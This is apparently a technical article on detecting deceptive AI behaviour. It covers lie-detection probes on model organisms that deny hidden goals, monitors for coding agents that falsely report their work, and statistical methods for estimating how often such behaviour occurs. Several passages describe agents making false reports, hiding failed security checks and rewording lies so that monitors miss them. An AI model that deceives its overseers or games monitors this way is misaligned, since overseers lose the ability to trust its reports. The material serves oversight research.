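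The effect of using more families was less clear. The team trained 640 probes with different numbers of families while keeping the number of rows fixed. With 6,000 rows, using several families was often better than using one. With 39,000 rows, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. The dataset's success therefore seems to come more from its size than from having as many as 28 families, although the experiment did not test a very large dataset with only one or two.

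### Hidden goals and the model's own answer

The FIBS probes also detected many lies about hidden goals, including lies by the UK AI Security Institute's model organisms, on which earlier probes had performed poorly. Across those seven organisms and the Bird Labs organism that FAR.AI trained, the team's largest type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. A simpler method, the model's self-report computed from its yes-or-no probabilities, did just as well, with a median of 0.913.

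This baseline is important because both methods use the same follow-up question. Much of the probe's success in this test could come from the model's tendency to admit or deny the lie, which the output probabilities already reflect. The probe had a clearer advantage on agents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught more side-task steps than self-report did for each of the three largest agents, in both benchmarks. Self-report needs no training data, so an operator should include it in any comparison.

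Changing one line of the system prompt can affect a detector, as tests on the Bird Labs organism show. The organism has a hidden goal only with enterprise customers, but it tells both enterprise customers and free users that it has none. For enterprise customers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. For free users, its AUROC fell to 0.75 and it flagged only 2% of the denials.

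Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is not a knowing falsehood, and the probe correctly does not flag it. But an auditor usually wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal in any setting. An auditor who tested only as a free user would miss the goal almost completely, and no recalibration on free users' conversations would reveal it. The auditor would have to vary the context, such as the customer's tier, and look for settings in which the score changes.

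### Why some monitors transfer

The studies use different models, targets and thresholds, so none of them establishes why one monitor transfers and another fails. They do suggest several explanations a developer could test.

One question is whether the score's calculation still works when the input changes. The Gemini linear probe's average failed on long prompts. The FIBS probes always read a short question and answer at the end, so a longer transcript doesn't add tokens to the average. Subtracting the "Yes" and "No" scores may also remove differences between settings. In a separate test on politically sensitive questions, adding the follow-up and the subtraction improved every type of probe on the larger Qwen models. The method still depends on the model carrying relevant information into the final exchange, which may explain why it worked poorly on small models such as Qwen3.5-2B, where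 the best probe caught only 14% of side-task steps at the 1% rate.

Another question is whether the probe is refitted for each model. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the FIBS transcripts through each model and trained new probes on the resulting activations, rather than moving a finished probe from one model to another. Since most of the labels depend only on the transcript, this required no new labelling. The coding company could do the same when it replaces the model behind its agents. It would still need some new labels for testing, because the old transcripts can't show how the new agents word their false reports.

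The apparent contrast between success and failure is also partly due to the teams measuring different things. MTK's mean AUROC was above 0.91 on all four chat models, even with harmless prompts from real users, so it would also look like a success if judged only by ranking. MTK failed when Tehabsim and colleagues fixed a threshold in advance and examined each attack family separately. Nobody has reported that test for the FIBS probes on agents. It would be simple to run on the existing data by setting the threshold on 13 of the SHADE-Arena scenarios, measuring false alarms on the fourteenth, and repeating until each scenario had been left out once.

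The company can run the same test across its clients. Suppose it has 500 harmless transcripts from each of ten clients. It sets the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on nine clients, counts false alarms for the tenth, and repeats this for each client. A true rate of 1% would usually produce between one and ten false alarms per client, or 0.2% to 2%. If one client's rate is 4%, that is unlikely to be chance, and the company should expect that some new clients could have rates that high. To learn how a new agent model would affect the monitor, the company would have to leave out all the transcripts from one model version in the same way.

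## Estimating how often the behaviour occurs

The coding company's monitor flagged 1.0% of the month's transcripts, but only 0.5% contain a false report. More traffic would not bring the two figures together, because the gap comes from the monitor's errors and not from sampling. If q is the flagged share, π the base rate, T the recall and F the false-positive rate,

q − π = (1 − π)F − π(1 − T)

The monitor wrongly flags 700 transcripts and misses 200 real cases, so the flagged count is 500 too high. These errors cancel only when the base rate is F/(F + 1 − T), about 1.7% for this monitor. The flagged share is too high when the base rate is below this value and too low when it is above.

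### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows T and F, it can work back from the flagged share to the base rate. Solving q = πT + (1 − π)F for π, and writing S for the specificity, 1 − F, gives

π = (q − F) / (T − F) = (q + S − 1) / (T + S − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With 1.0% flagged, a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.993, the estimate is 0.003/0.593, or 0.51%. (Without rounding the specificity, it is exactly 0.50%.)

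The estimate depends heavily on the third decimal place of the specificity. If the true specificity is 0.991, the estimate falls to 0.17%. At 0.990 it is zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. An error of ten percentage points in recall changes the estimate less than an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity. With specificity at 0.993, a recall of 0.50 gives an estimate of 0.61% and a recall of 0.70 gives 0.43%.

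The cause is again the large number of harmless transcripts. Raising the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points produces about 100 more flags, which the formula converts into about 170 false reports that never happened. If false reports made up 20% of transcripts, an error of that size would be small relative to the estimate.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles this problem. A language model labels a daily sample of posts, and the company estimates what share of views went to posts that break its rules. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the measured violations false. The team therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. It normally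 reports the uncorrected rate and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. At the coding company, the false-positive rate is 70% of the measured rate.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The company has to estimate T and F from labels, so a confidence interval for the base rate must cover three sources of chance. If it estimates F from m₀ accurate reports and T from m₁ false ones, and the monitor scores N transcripts, then approximately

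Var(π̂) = [ q(1 − q)/N + (1 − π)² · F(1 − F)/m₀ + π² · T(1 − T)/m₁ ] / (T − F)²

Lee and colleagues build their interval for judge models on this formula. Suppose the company has labelled 2,000 accurate reports and 60 false ones. An interval that treated the error rates as known would run from about 0.40% to 0.61%. The full interval, which includes the uncertainty in those rates, runs from zero to 1.1%. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate. Dividing the same 2,060 labels equally between accurate and false reports would widen the margin from 0.63 to 0.86 percentage points.

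Small calibration sets create two further problems. If the monitor raises no false alarms on the labelled cases, the estimated false-positive rate is zero, and the formula uses that zero as if it were exact. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. The estimate of how often the behaviour occurs can also fall below zero, which happens when the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and set the estimate to zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. That 3.2% was the judge's estimated false-positive rate, based on three errors in 94 cases. Those results are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so a zero obtained this way is weak evidence that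 the behaviour is absent. The study's intervals do include this uncertainty, because it resampled the judge's error rates as well as the papers.

The company can remove most of this uncertainty by using the 200 flags that its engineer has already labelled. Since 60 were correct, the monitor caught about 300 false reports, and dividing by the recall of 0.60 gives an estimated total of 500. With recall estimated from 60 false reports, the 95% interval is about 0.37% to 0.67%, compared with zero to 1.1% before. The labels show what share of this month's flags are false alarms, so the company no longer needs a separate estimate of F. It still needs a recall estimate that applies to all of this month's false reports, including the ones the monitor missed.

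### Prediction-powered inference

With a random sample of labelled transcripts, the company could estimate the base rate without the monitor at all. Prediction-powered inference uses the monitor to improve on that estimate. Let Y be 1 for a false report and f be the monitor's output, here 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The average of Y over all traffic equals the average of f plus the average of Y − f. The company knows the average of f exactly, since the monitor scores everything, and it can estimate the average of Y − f from the labelled sample. Rearranged, the estimate is

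π̂ = Ȳ(labelled) + [ f̄(all traffic) − f̄(labelled) ]

Suppose the company labels 2,000 random transcripts and finds ten false reports, or 0.50%. The monitor flagged 22 of the 2,000, or 1.1%, but it flags only 1.0% of all traffic, which would be 20 transcripts in a sample this size. Because the sample has too many flagged transcripts, it probably has too many false reports as well. The method adjusts for this by subtracting the difference between the two flag rates, which gives an estimate of 0.50% − (1.1% − 1.0%), or 0.40%.

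It adjusts by too much here. Subtracting two whole cases would make sense if every flag were correct, but only about three in ten are. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the adjustment by a number λ:

π̂ = Ȳ(labelled) + λ · [ f̄(all traffic) − f̄(labelled) ]

With λ at 0, the estimate uses the labels alone, and with λ at 1 it is the original method. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, because the two monitor averages are equal in expectation. The company can therefore choose the value that minimises the variance:

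λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

This is the slope of a regression of the labels on the monitor's output. For a yes-or-no monitor, it equals the rate of false reports among flagged transcripts minus the rate among the others, here 30% − 0.2%, or about 0.30. *FAB-PPI* (2025) gives the version for labelled and unlabelled sets that do not overlap, which divides the slope by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of labelled cases and N is the number of unlabelled cases.

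The Rogan–Gladen estimate fits the same formula. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when T and F come from the same labelled sample, the correction amounts to setting λ to 1/(T − F). If the monitor flagged six of the ten false reports in the company's sample, the data give four different answers:

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
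|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.50% | ±0.31 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 | 0.47% | ±0.28 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.40% | ±0.42 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.69 | 0.33% | ±0.67 |

The margins depend on knowing the monitor's true error rates and on a normal approximation, which is rough with ten real cases. An exact interval from the labels alone would be 0.24% to 0.92%.

Two of the three methods that use the monitor do worse than ignoring it, and the tuned one does only slightly better. Tuning removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between Y and f. For a rare behaviour this is close to recall times precision, which is 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% for the company's monitor. With tuning, its 2,000 labels give an estimate about as accurate as 2,430 labels would without the monitor. A monitor with 90% recall and 90% precision would remove about 81% of the variance, making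 the same 2,000 labels equivalent to more than 10,000. A company can multiply recall by precision to judge whether the method is worth the effort before setting it up.

The monitor can output a score instead of a flag. A score that separates likely from unlikely cases can correlate better with the labels, and fitting a map from scores to probabilities may improve the correlation further. But if the company fits the map on the same labels it uses for the adjustment, the interval becomes too narrow. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78.6% of the time when the labelled share was 0.1, the smallest tested. Cross-fitting, which divides the labels into parts and scores each part with a map fitted on the others, largely solved this.

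Rare behaviour causes another problem for the method. A random sample of 200 transcripts has a 37% chance of containing no false reports. If it contains none, the labelled mean and the estimated λ are both zero, so the method returns a base rate of zero with no margin of error. The company should then use the rule of three instead. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to help choose what to label, reports that its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have on a dataset of rare events.

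### Portable error rates or a random sample

Rogan–Gladen requires the monitor's recall and false-positive rate to be the same in the labelled cases as in the traffic. The base rate can differ, so a company can reuse old labels or a test set in which half the cases show the behaviour. Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about the monitor, but its labels must come from a random sample of the traffic in question, or from a properly weighted stratified sample.

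Suppose the company applies last month's labels to this month. The table shows the average estimate each method would give if the base rate doubled and, separately, after the move to longer sessions that raised false alarms from 700 to 1,450.

| Change | True rate | Rogan–Gladen | Original method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate doubles | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.80% | 0.59% |
| More long sessions | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.25% | 0.72% |

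Lee and colleagues used a simulated judge to demonstrate the pattern in the first row. They held the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Of the five estimators they compared, those that relied on the calibration set's base rate became biased, and Rogan–Gladen did not. But their simulation assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. The second row covers the case where the verdict also depends on something else, such as session length.

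There is good evidence that a monitor's false-positive rate often changes from one dataset to another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary requests from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of user conversations, after the same filtering. With a recall of 60% and an assumed false-positive rate of 1%, the correction would give an estimate that 1.7% to 4.4% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M requests were harmful, even if none were. The rate can also vary within one source. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector flagged 11.8% of benign runs, 21.8% of failed attacks and 38.7% of a group of harder negative cases.

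Pinterest reduces this risk by having people check a random part of each day's sample, so that the error rates come from the traffic they apply to. Dobi and colleagues note that examples collected for convenience could misstate these rates, since the language model may make more mistakes on some kinds of post. But a company with such a random sample can also use prediction-powered inference, and PPI++ gives a smaller margin of error from the same labels. The case for Rogan–Gladen is strongest when a company cannot label current traffic and has good reason to think that only the base rate has changed. The company should then report the estimate for several plausible false-positive rates.

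### Tests on judge models

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every rate. Using their pilot method to allocate the labels gave shorter intervals than splitting them equally.

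They then tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes used for calibration, the correction reduced the bias for all six models they studied, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

Even with the bias removed, an estimate that uses the judge can be less precise than one from the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also worked out when the corrected estimate has the lower variance. A judge with equal recall and specificity needs at least 85% of each, even at a base rate of 50%, where the correction has the greatest advantage. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. With labels from a random sample, the corrected estimate from the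 company's monitor would have more than four times the variance of an estimate from the labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that when the labels are a large random sample, the original prediction-powered method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. With a yes-or-no judge, PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve. For ratings on a scale, a flexible model of the relation between rating and label can have a lower variance than PPI++.

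The simulations used 2,000 cases, base rates of 10% to 90%, judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, and labels for 1% to 10% of the cases. All the corrected methods had roughly the intended coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value). PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the original method. With the weakest judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, and with only 20 labels the estimate was also noticeably biased. No simulation covered a base rate near 0.5%.

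On real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, the average 90% interval for the win rate was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. But Chen and colleagues did not compare these with intervals from the human labels alone. Each test used 41 to 49 human labels, which by the usual formula would give a 90% interval only 0.23 to 0.26 wide for a win rate near 50%. So even PPI++ may have gained nothing from these judges, the stronger of which had recall and specificity adding up to at most 1.46.

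The two teams make different recommendations because they start from different assumptions. Lee and colleagues want an estimate that remains valid when the base rate changes after calibration, while Chen and colleagues assume a random labelled sample and look for the narrowest interval.

### One calibration set for several models

A company could measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every model it evaluates if those rates depended only on the judge. Fiedler tested this shortcut with judges that read answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with the final choice removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and used them to correct the scores of both that model and Gemma 3 12B.

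The corrected estimate was badly wrong on the biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction treated Gemma's lower acceptance rate as evidence of worse answers and put its accuracy at 24.4%. This made Gemma appear 33 percentage points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49), when it was actually 4.8 points ahead. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but by only 12.7 points.

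Let A be the model under evaluation and B the one that supplied the labels. The bias that remains however many labels the company collects is

bias = [ π · (T_A − T_B) + (1 − π) · (F_A − F_B) ] / (T_B − F_B)

where π is the true rate for model A. The denominator is Youden's J, a measure of how well the judge separates the two classes, and a low value magnifies any difference between the models. In Fiedler's tests most answers were correct, so differences in recall mattered most. For a rare behaviour, the false-positive rate dominates. If the company's new agents triggered false alarms on 0.1 points more of their accurate reports, the estimate would be 0.17 points too high.

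Labelling each model's own answers removes this bias but not the noise. When calibrated on Gemma's answers, the Rogan–Gladen method estimated its biology accuracy at 57.5%, with an interval from 0% to 100%. PPI++, which needs labels for each model, estimated 80.7% and put Gemma ahead. However, its estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large, and the interval excluded the true lead. Chance may explain part of that error, since all these results come from a single random split of the questions. When the judge is poor, λ moves towards zero and PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, so it avoids the extreme errors of the Rogan–Gladen method.

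Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J for each model, and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share calibration, but sharing can still be unsafe without one. On the maths questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost level. The check also requires labels for every model, which reduces the labour that sharing saves.

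When a behaviour is rare, the company should compare the agent models' false-positive rates rather than their values of Youden's J. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.7% to 1.0% with the new agents, J would fall only from 0.593 to 0.590, a change that no practical labelled sample could detect. But that rise in the false-positive rate is enough to turn an estimate of 0.51% into zero, or to make false reports appear to have doubled when their number is the same. The company can compare the rates by labelling a random sample of flags from each agent model.

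## Judging whether a change in the signal means a change in the behaviour

Suppose the coding company releases a new version of its agents. The next month, the monitor again checks 100,000 transcripts and flags 800 of them instead of 1,000. False reports have risen from 500 to 700, but the company announces that its agents have become more honest.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 500 | 700 |
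| Recall | 60% | 20% |
| Correct flags | 300 | 140 |
| False alarms | 700 | 660 |
| Total flags | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of flagged transcripts with a false report | 30% | 17.5% |
| Share of unflagged transcripts with a false report | 0.20% | 0.56% |

With π, T and F again standing for the base rate, recall and false-positive rate, and subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new versions, the flagged share changes by

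(T₀ − F₀)(π₁ − π₀) + π₁(T₁ − T₀) + (1 − π₁)(F₁ − F₀)

The extra false reports add about 119 flags, the lower recall removes 280, and the slightly lower false-positive rate removes 39. Only the first of these effects reflects a change in the agents' honesty.

Engineers would not detect the rise in false reports by checking the monitor's accuracy on single transcripts. With either version, a flagged transcript is far more likely to contain a false report than an unflagged one, so the monitor still helps engineers decide what to read. Checking only the flagged transcripts would mislead them, because they would find 140 correct flags where there used to be 300 and conclude that false reports had more than halved. The rise is in the unflagged transcripts, where the rate of false reports increased from 0.20% to 0.56%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance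 level, the company would have to label about 4,600 unflagged transcripts from each version.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A trial may measure blood glucose because deaths from heart disease take years to accumulate. In the company's case, the new version is the treatment, a flag is the surrogate, and a false report is the true endpoint.

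The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate must provide a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, a cancer study, lists the four criteria that researchers use to check this:

- the treatment affects the true endpoint;
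- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the surrogate predicts the true endpoint;
- the surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on the true endpoint.

The company's monitor meets every condition except the last. If flags captured the full effect of the new version, the share of false reports would be the same for both versions of the agent, at 30% among flagged transcripts and 0.20% among the others, and 800 flags would mean about 440 false reports in total.

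This last criterion is too strict for a monitor. Suppose false reports had risen to 700 while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same. Flags would have risen to about 1,119, correctly indicating the direction of the change. But the monitor would still have failed the criterion, because the share of false reports among flagged transcripts would have risen from 30% to 38%. The criterion suits a surrogate on the causal path from treatment to outcome, as a tumour's growth may be between a drug and survival, whereas a flag comes after the false report and has no part in causing it.

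Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, instead compared results across many trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that this approach yields two measures. Individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint agree among patients. Trial-level R² measures how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint across trials. Weir and Taylor also quote British guidance that warns against relying on patient-level association alone, especially from a single trial.

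Each model update counts as one trial for the company. Suppose its engineers labelled enough transcripts at five earlier updates to know how the number of false reports changed at each one.

| Update | Change in flags | Change in false reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | +150 | +210 |
| B | −80 | −100 |
| C | +40 | +90 |
| D | −200 | −260 |
| E | +90 | +60 |
| New version | −200 | +200 |

Across updates A to E, the trial-level R² is 0.96. The company could also calculate a surrogate threshold effect. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) defines this as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the true endpoint. Here it is a fall of about 118 flags. The new version reduced flags by much more than that, and a regression on the five updates predicts between 88 and 424 fewer false reports, but there were actually 200 more.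 Trial-level validation is the right kind of evidence for the company's claim, but it supports predictions only about changes that resemble earlier ones.

### The surrogate paradox

The company's result is an instance of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the true outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that is positively associated with that outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a medical example. Regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

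*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging this risk. The first is whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The equivalent here would be the new agents making more false reports in cautious wording that the monitor misses. The second is whether a common cause might explain the association between surrogate and outcome. If long sessions produce both flags and false reports, an update that shortens sessions could reduce flags without making the agents any more honest about a given task. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others. An update could remove false alarms from short sessions while false reports increased in long ones. The company could not confidently rule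 out any of these.

Statisticians have identified conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox. But as Hsiao, Tian and Parast point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), researchers can check these conditions only in an earlier study where they measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The conditions protect a new study only if the relation between the two stays the same. Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how far that relation would have to change to reverse the conclusion. They simulate many relations that differ from the earlier one by a limited amount and count how often the treatment is harmful.

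The company can do a simple version by hand. If the false-positive rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points, flags would drop to 800 without any change in the number of false reports, so the drop in flags is weak evidence of improvement. But suppose labels from the new version showed that recall had fallen by at most ten percentage points and the false-positive rate by at most 0.1. If there were still 500 false reports, the monitor would have raised at least 850 flags, so 800 would indicate a real improvement.

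*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shrinks the weight on a surrogate towards zero when the data can't rule out that the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions. As a result, the method predicts less well when the surrogate would have been reliable.

### Offline scores and product launches

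In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, applies trial-level validation to AI products. The paper is about when a team that changes a prompt or a model can rely on an eval alone, meaning an offline set of test tasks that a judge model often marks. To find out whether a change helps users, a team normally runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with the rest.

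Schultzberg proves that an eval can be valid on single cases but not across changes, and vice versa, by constructing an example of each. In the first, every product change affects users only through the eval score, as Prentice's criteria require, but a higher score helps users in half of the changes and harms them in the other half. The size of an improvement on the eval therefore doesn't predict whether users benefit. In the second, each change has exactly the same effect on the eval as on users, but Prentice's main condition fails because the score on a single case is only a noisy measurement.

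To learn whether a particular eval predicts user outcomes, a team needs a log of past changes with both effects measured. Noise in these measurements makes the relation look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation. Let V be the variance of the true effects across changes and e² the variance of the measurement error, with subscript S for the eval and Y for the user outcome. If the two errors are uncorrelated, then in a large log

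observed R² = [V_S / (V_S + e_S²)] · [V_Y / (V_Y + e_Y²)] · true R²

In Schultzberg's running example, a customer-support agent, V_S is 4 and e_S² is 1, so V_S/(V_S + e_S²) is 0.8. V_Y and e_Y² are both 0.09, so V_Y/(V_Y + e_Y²) is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the R² calculated from the log is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team could easily discard a useful eval because of that low figure.

Measurement error lowers the estimated R², and subtracting the known error variances before calculating it corrects for this. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by 0.17.

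The correction can mislead if the two errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, it turned a true R² of 0.60 into an average estimate of 0.86. The coding company would have this problem if it counted flags and false reports in the same transcripts, because a sample that happened to contain extra false reports would also contain extra flags. It should measure the two changes on separate random samples.

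### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg uses the corrected relation to decide what to do with each new change. Let x be its measured effect on the eval, m_S and m_Y the average true effects of past changes, and C the covariance between the true effects. Assuming that the effects and the errors follow normal distributions, the expected effect on users is

m(x) = m_Y + [C / (V_S + e_S²)] · (x − m_S)

with variance v = V_Y − C² / (V_S + e_S²). The probability that the change does not help users is Φ(−m(x)/√v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team ships the change without a test if this probability is at most a chosen limit α, kills it if the probability that it does help is at most α, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

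For the support agent, with α at 10%, the team would ship changes that raise the eval score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop those that lower it by 3.02 or more. The team would ship about 14% of changes, drop 6% and still need to test the other 80%. If the true R² were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the shipping threshold would rise to 4.84 points and the team would ship fewer than 3% of changes.

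A judge whose accuracy differs between versions can reverse the sign of the measured effect. If its recall and specificity are the same for both versions, it shrinks every effect by the same factor without changing its direction. In Schultzberg's example, the judge correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones from the old version. The new version raises the share of good answers by two points, to 65%, but the judge correctly labels only 87% of its good answers, three points fewer than before. The measured effect is 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65, or −0.25 points. Adding test tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. The coding company's reversal has the same cause, and it happens more easily there because false reports are rare.

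Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a media site that tested alternative headlines on random groups of readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both were measured well, with ratios of 0.93 and 0.74 in the attenuation formula, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100, so every change would have gone to an A/B test.

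This case shows that measuring two quantities precisely doesn't make one a predictor of the other. It doesn't show that judge models can't predict clicks, because Schultzberg asked the judge how informative the headlines were, and informative headlines aren't necessarily the ones people click.

### From product metrics to safety monitors

The independence proof, the attenuation formula and the sign reversal are mathematical results, so they apply to false reports as well as to clicks. The shipping rule is harder to apply to a safety monitor, and Schultzberg did not test it on one.

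Estimating the rule reliably takes many past changes. When Schultzberg estimated it from simulated logs of 100 changes, with a 5% limit on harmful or useless launches, one log in five produced a rule that broke the limit. Few companies have released 100 comparable models. They could add prompt edits and other small changes to the log, but pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation that neither kind has on its own. In one constructed case, two groups that each have an R² of zero have an R² of 0.81 when combined. In a simulation meant to resemble prompt edits and model replacements, R² was 0.72 for the edits and 0.02 for the replacements. Under the pooled rule, again with a 5% limit, 10.6% of the model replacements shipped were failures.

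The true outcome also takes more work to measure, because the coding company has to label transcripts, whereas a website records clicks automatically. With random samples, the company would need about 23,400 labels from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 500 false reports to 700.

Assuming normal distributions is also riskier in safety work. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, one change in five came from a group with a weaker relation between eval and outcome. The estimated R² was about right, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help users, above the limit of 10%. An agent that has learned to word its false reports differently could be such an exception, and the company most needs to catch that one. The rule also limits only how often a change goes in the wrong direction, not how much damage it does. A model that conceals failed security checks could do far more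 damage than a slightly worse headline that loses some clicks.

### Accepting and rejecting proxies at Meta

Darmon and colleagues report how Meta applied the *proxymate* framework to six of its own measurement problems. The framework checks whether the labelled cases represent the population, whether the proxy is accurate on single cases, whether it gives the right total, and whether its relation to the target holds across experiments or periods. Meta adopted a proxy in four cases, one of them after adjusting it, and rejected every candidate in the other two. Six chosen applications can't establish how often proxies fail in general. Meta also altered the published figures for confidentiality, although it says the conclusions are unaffected.

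Schultzberg proved that a score can be poor on single cases and still track changes, and a proxy used at Meta is a practical example. Meta wanted to know how product changes affect revenue after customers fail to pay, which takes more than 60 days to observe, so it built a model to predict the final figure. The predictions for single cases were too noisy to pass the precision checks. But across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variance in the actual effects, and the direction was right in 23 comparisons. Meta now uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive, and waits for the real figure when it needs the size. However, four wrong directions in 27 would be a lot for a safety decision.

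The scam detectors failed in the opposite way. Meta tested three detectors for estimating how common scams were on a messaging platform, one based on human review and two on language models. The human-review detector agreed closely with experts on accounts from a review queue, but suspicious accounts were far more common in that queue than on the platform as a whole. After Meta reweighted the sample to match the whole platform, the three detectors had recall between 17% and 32%, and Meta rejected them all. These figures are themselves uncertain because the weighting checks failed. In the remaining case, rejection kept Meta from training an advertising model on biased outcomes.

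### Widening the interval

A company that has to rely on a proxy can at least allow for how wrong it has been before. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, collect past cases in which someone measured both the proxy and the true quantity. They calculate the average error ρ of the proxy estimate and the variance γ² of those errors, after subtracting the part due to sampling. If the new proxy estimate is θ̂, with sampling variance σ², the adjusted 95% interval is

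θ̂ − ρ ± 1.96 · √(σ² + γ²)

More traffic reduces σ² but not γ², so the interval stops narrowing once the proxy's own inconsistency dominates.

One test of the method used toxic comments from 25 online publications, with a text classifier as the proxy. Each publication in turn served as the new case, and success meant that the proxy's interval overlapped the one from the true labels. The adjustment raised the overlap rate from 64% to 96%, but it also widened the average interval from half the width of the label-based one to 1.3 times its width. On a set of long-term experiments, overlap rose from 68% to 100% and relative width from 1.2 to 2.9. Overlap is a lenient test, since a wide enough interval overlaps almost anything.

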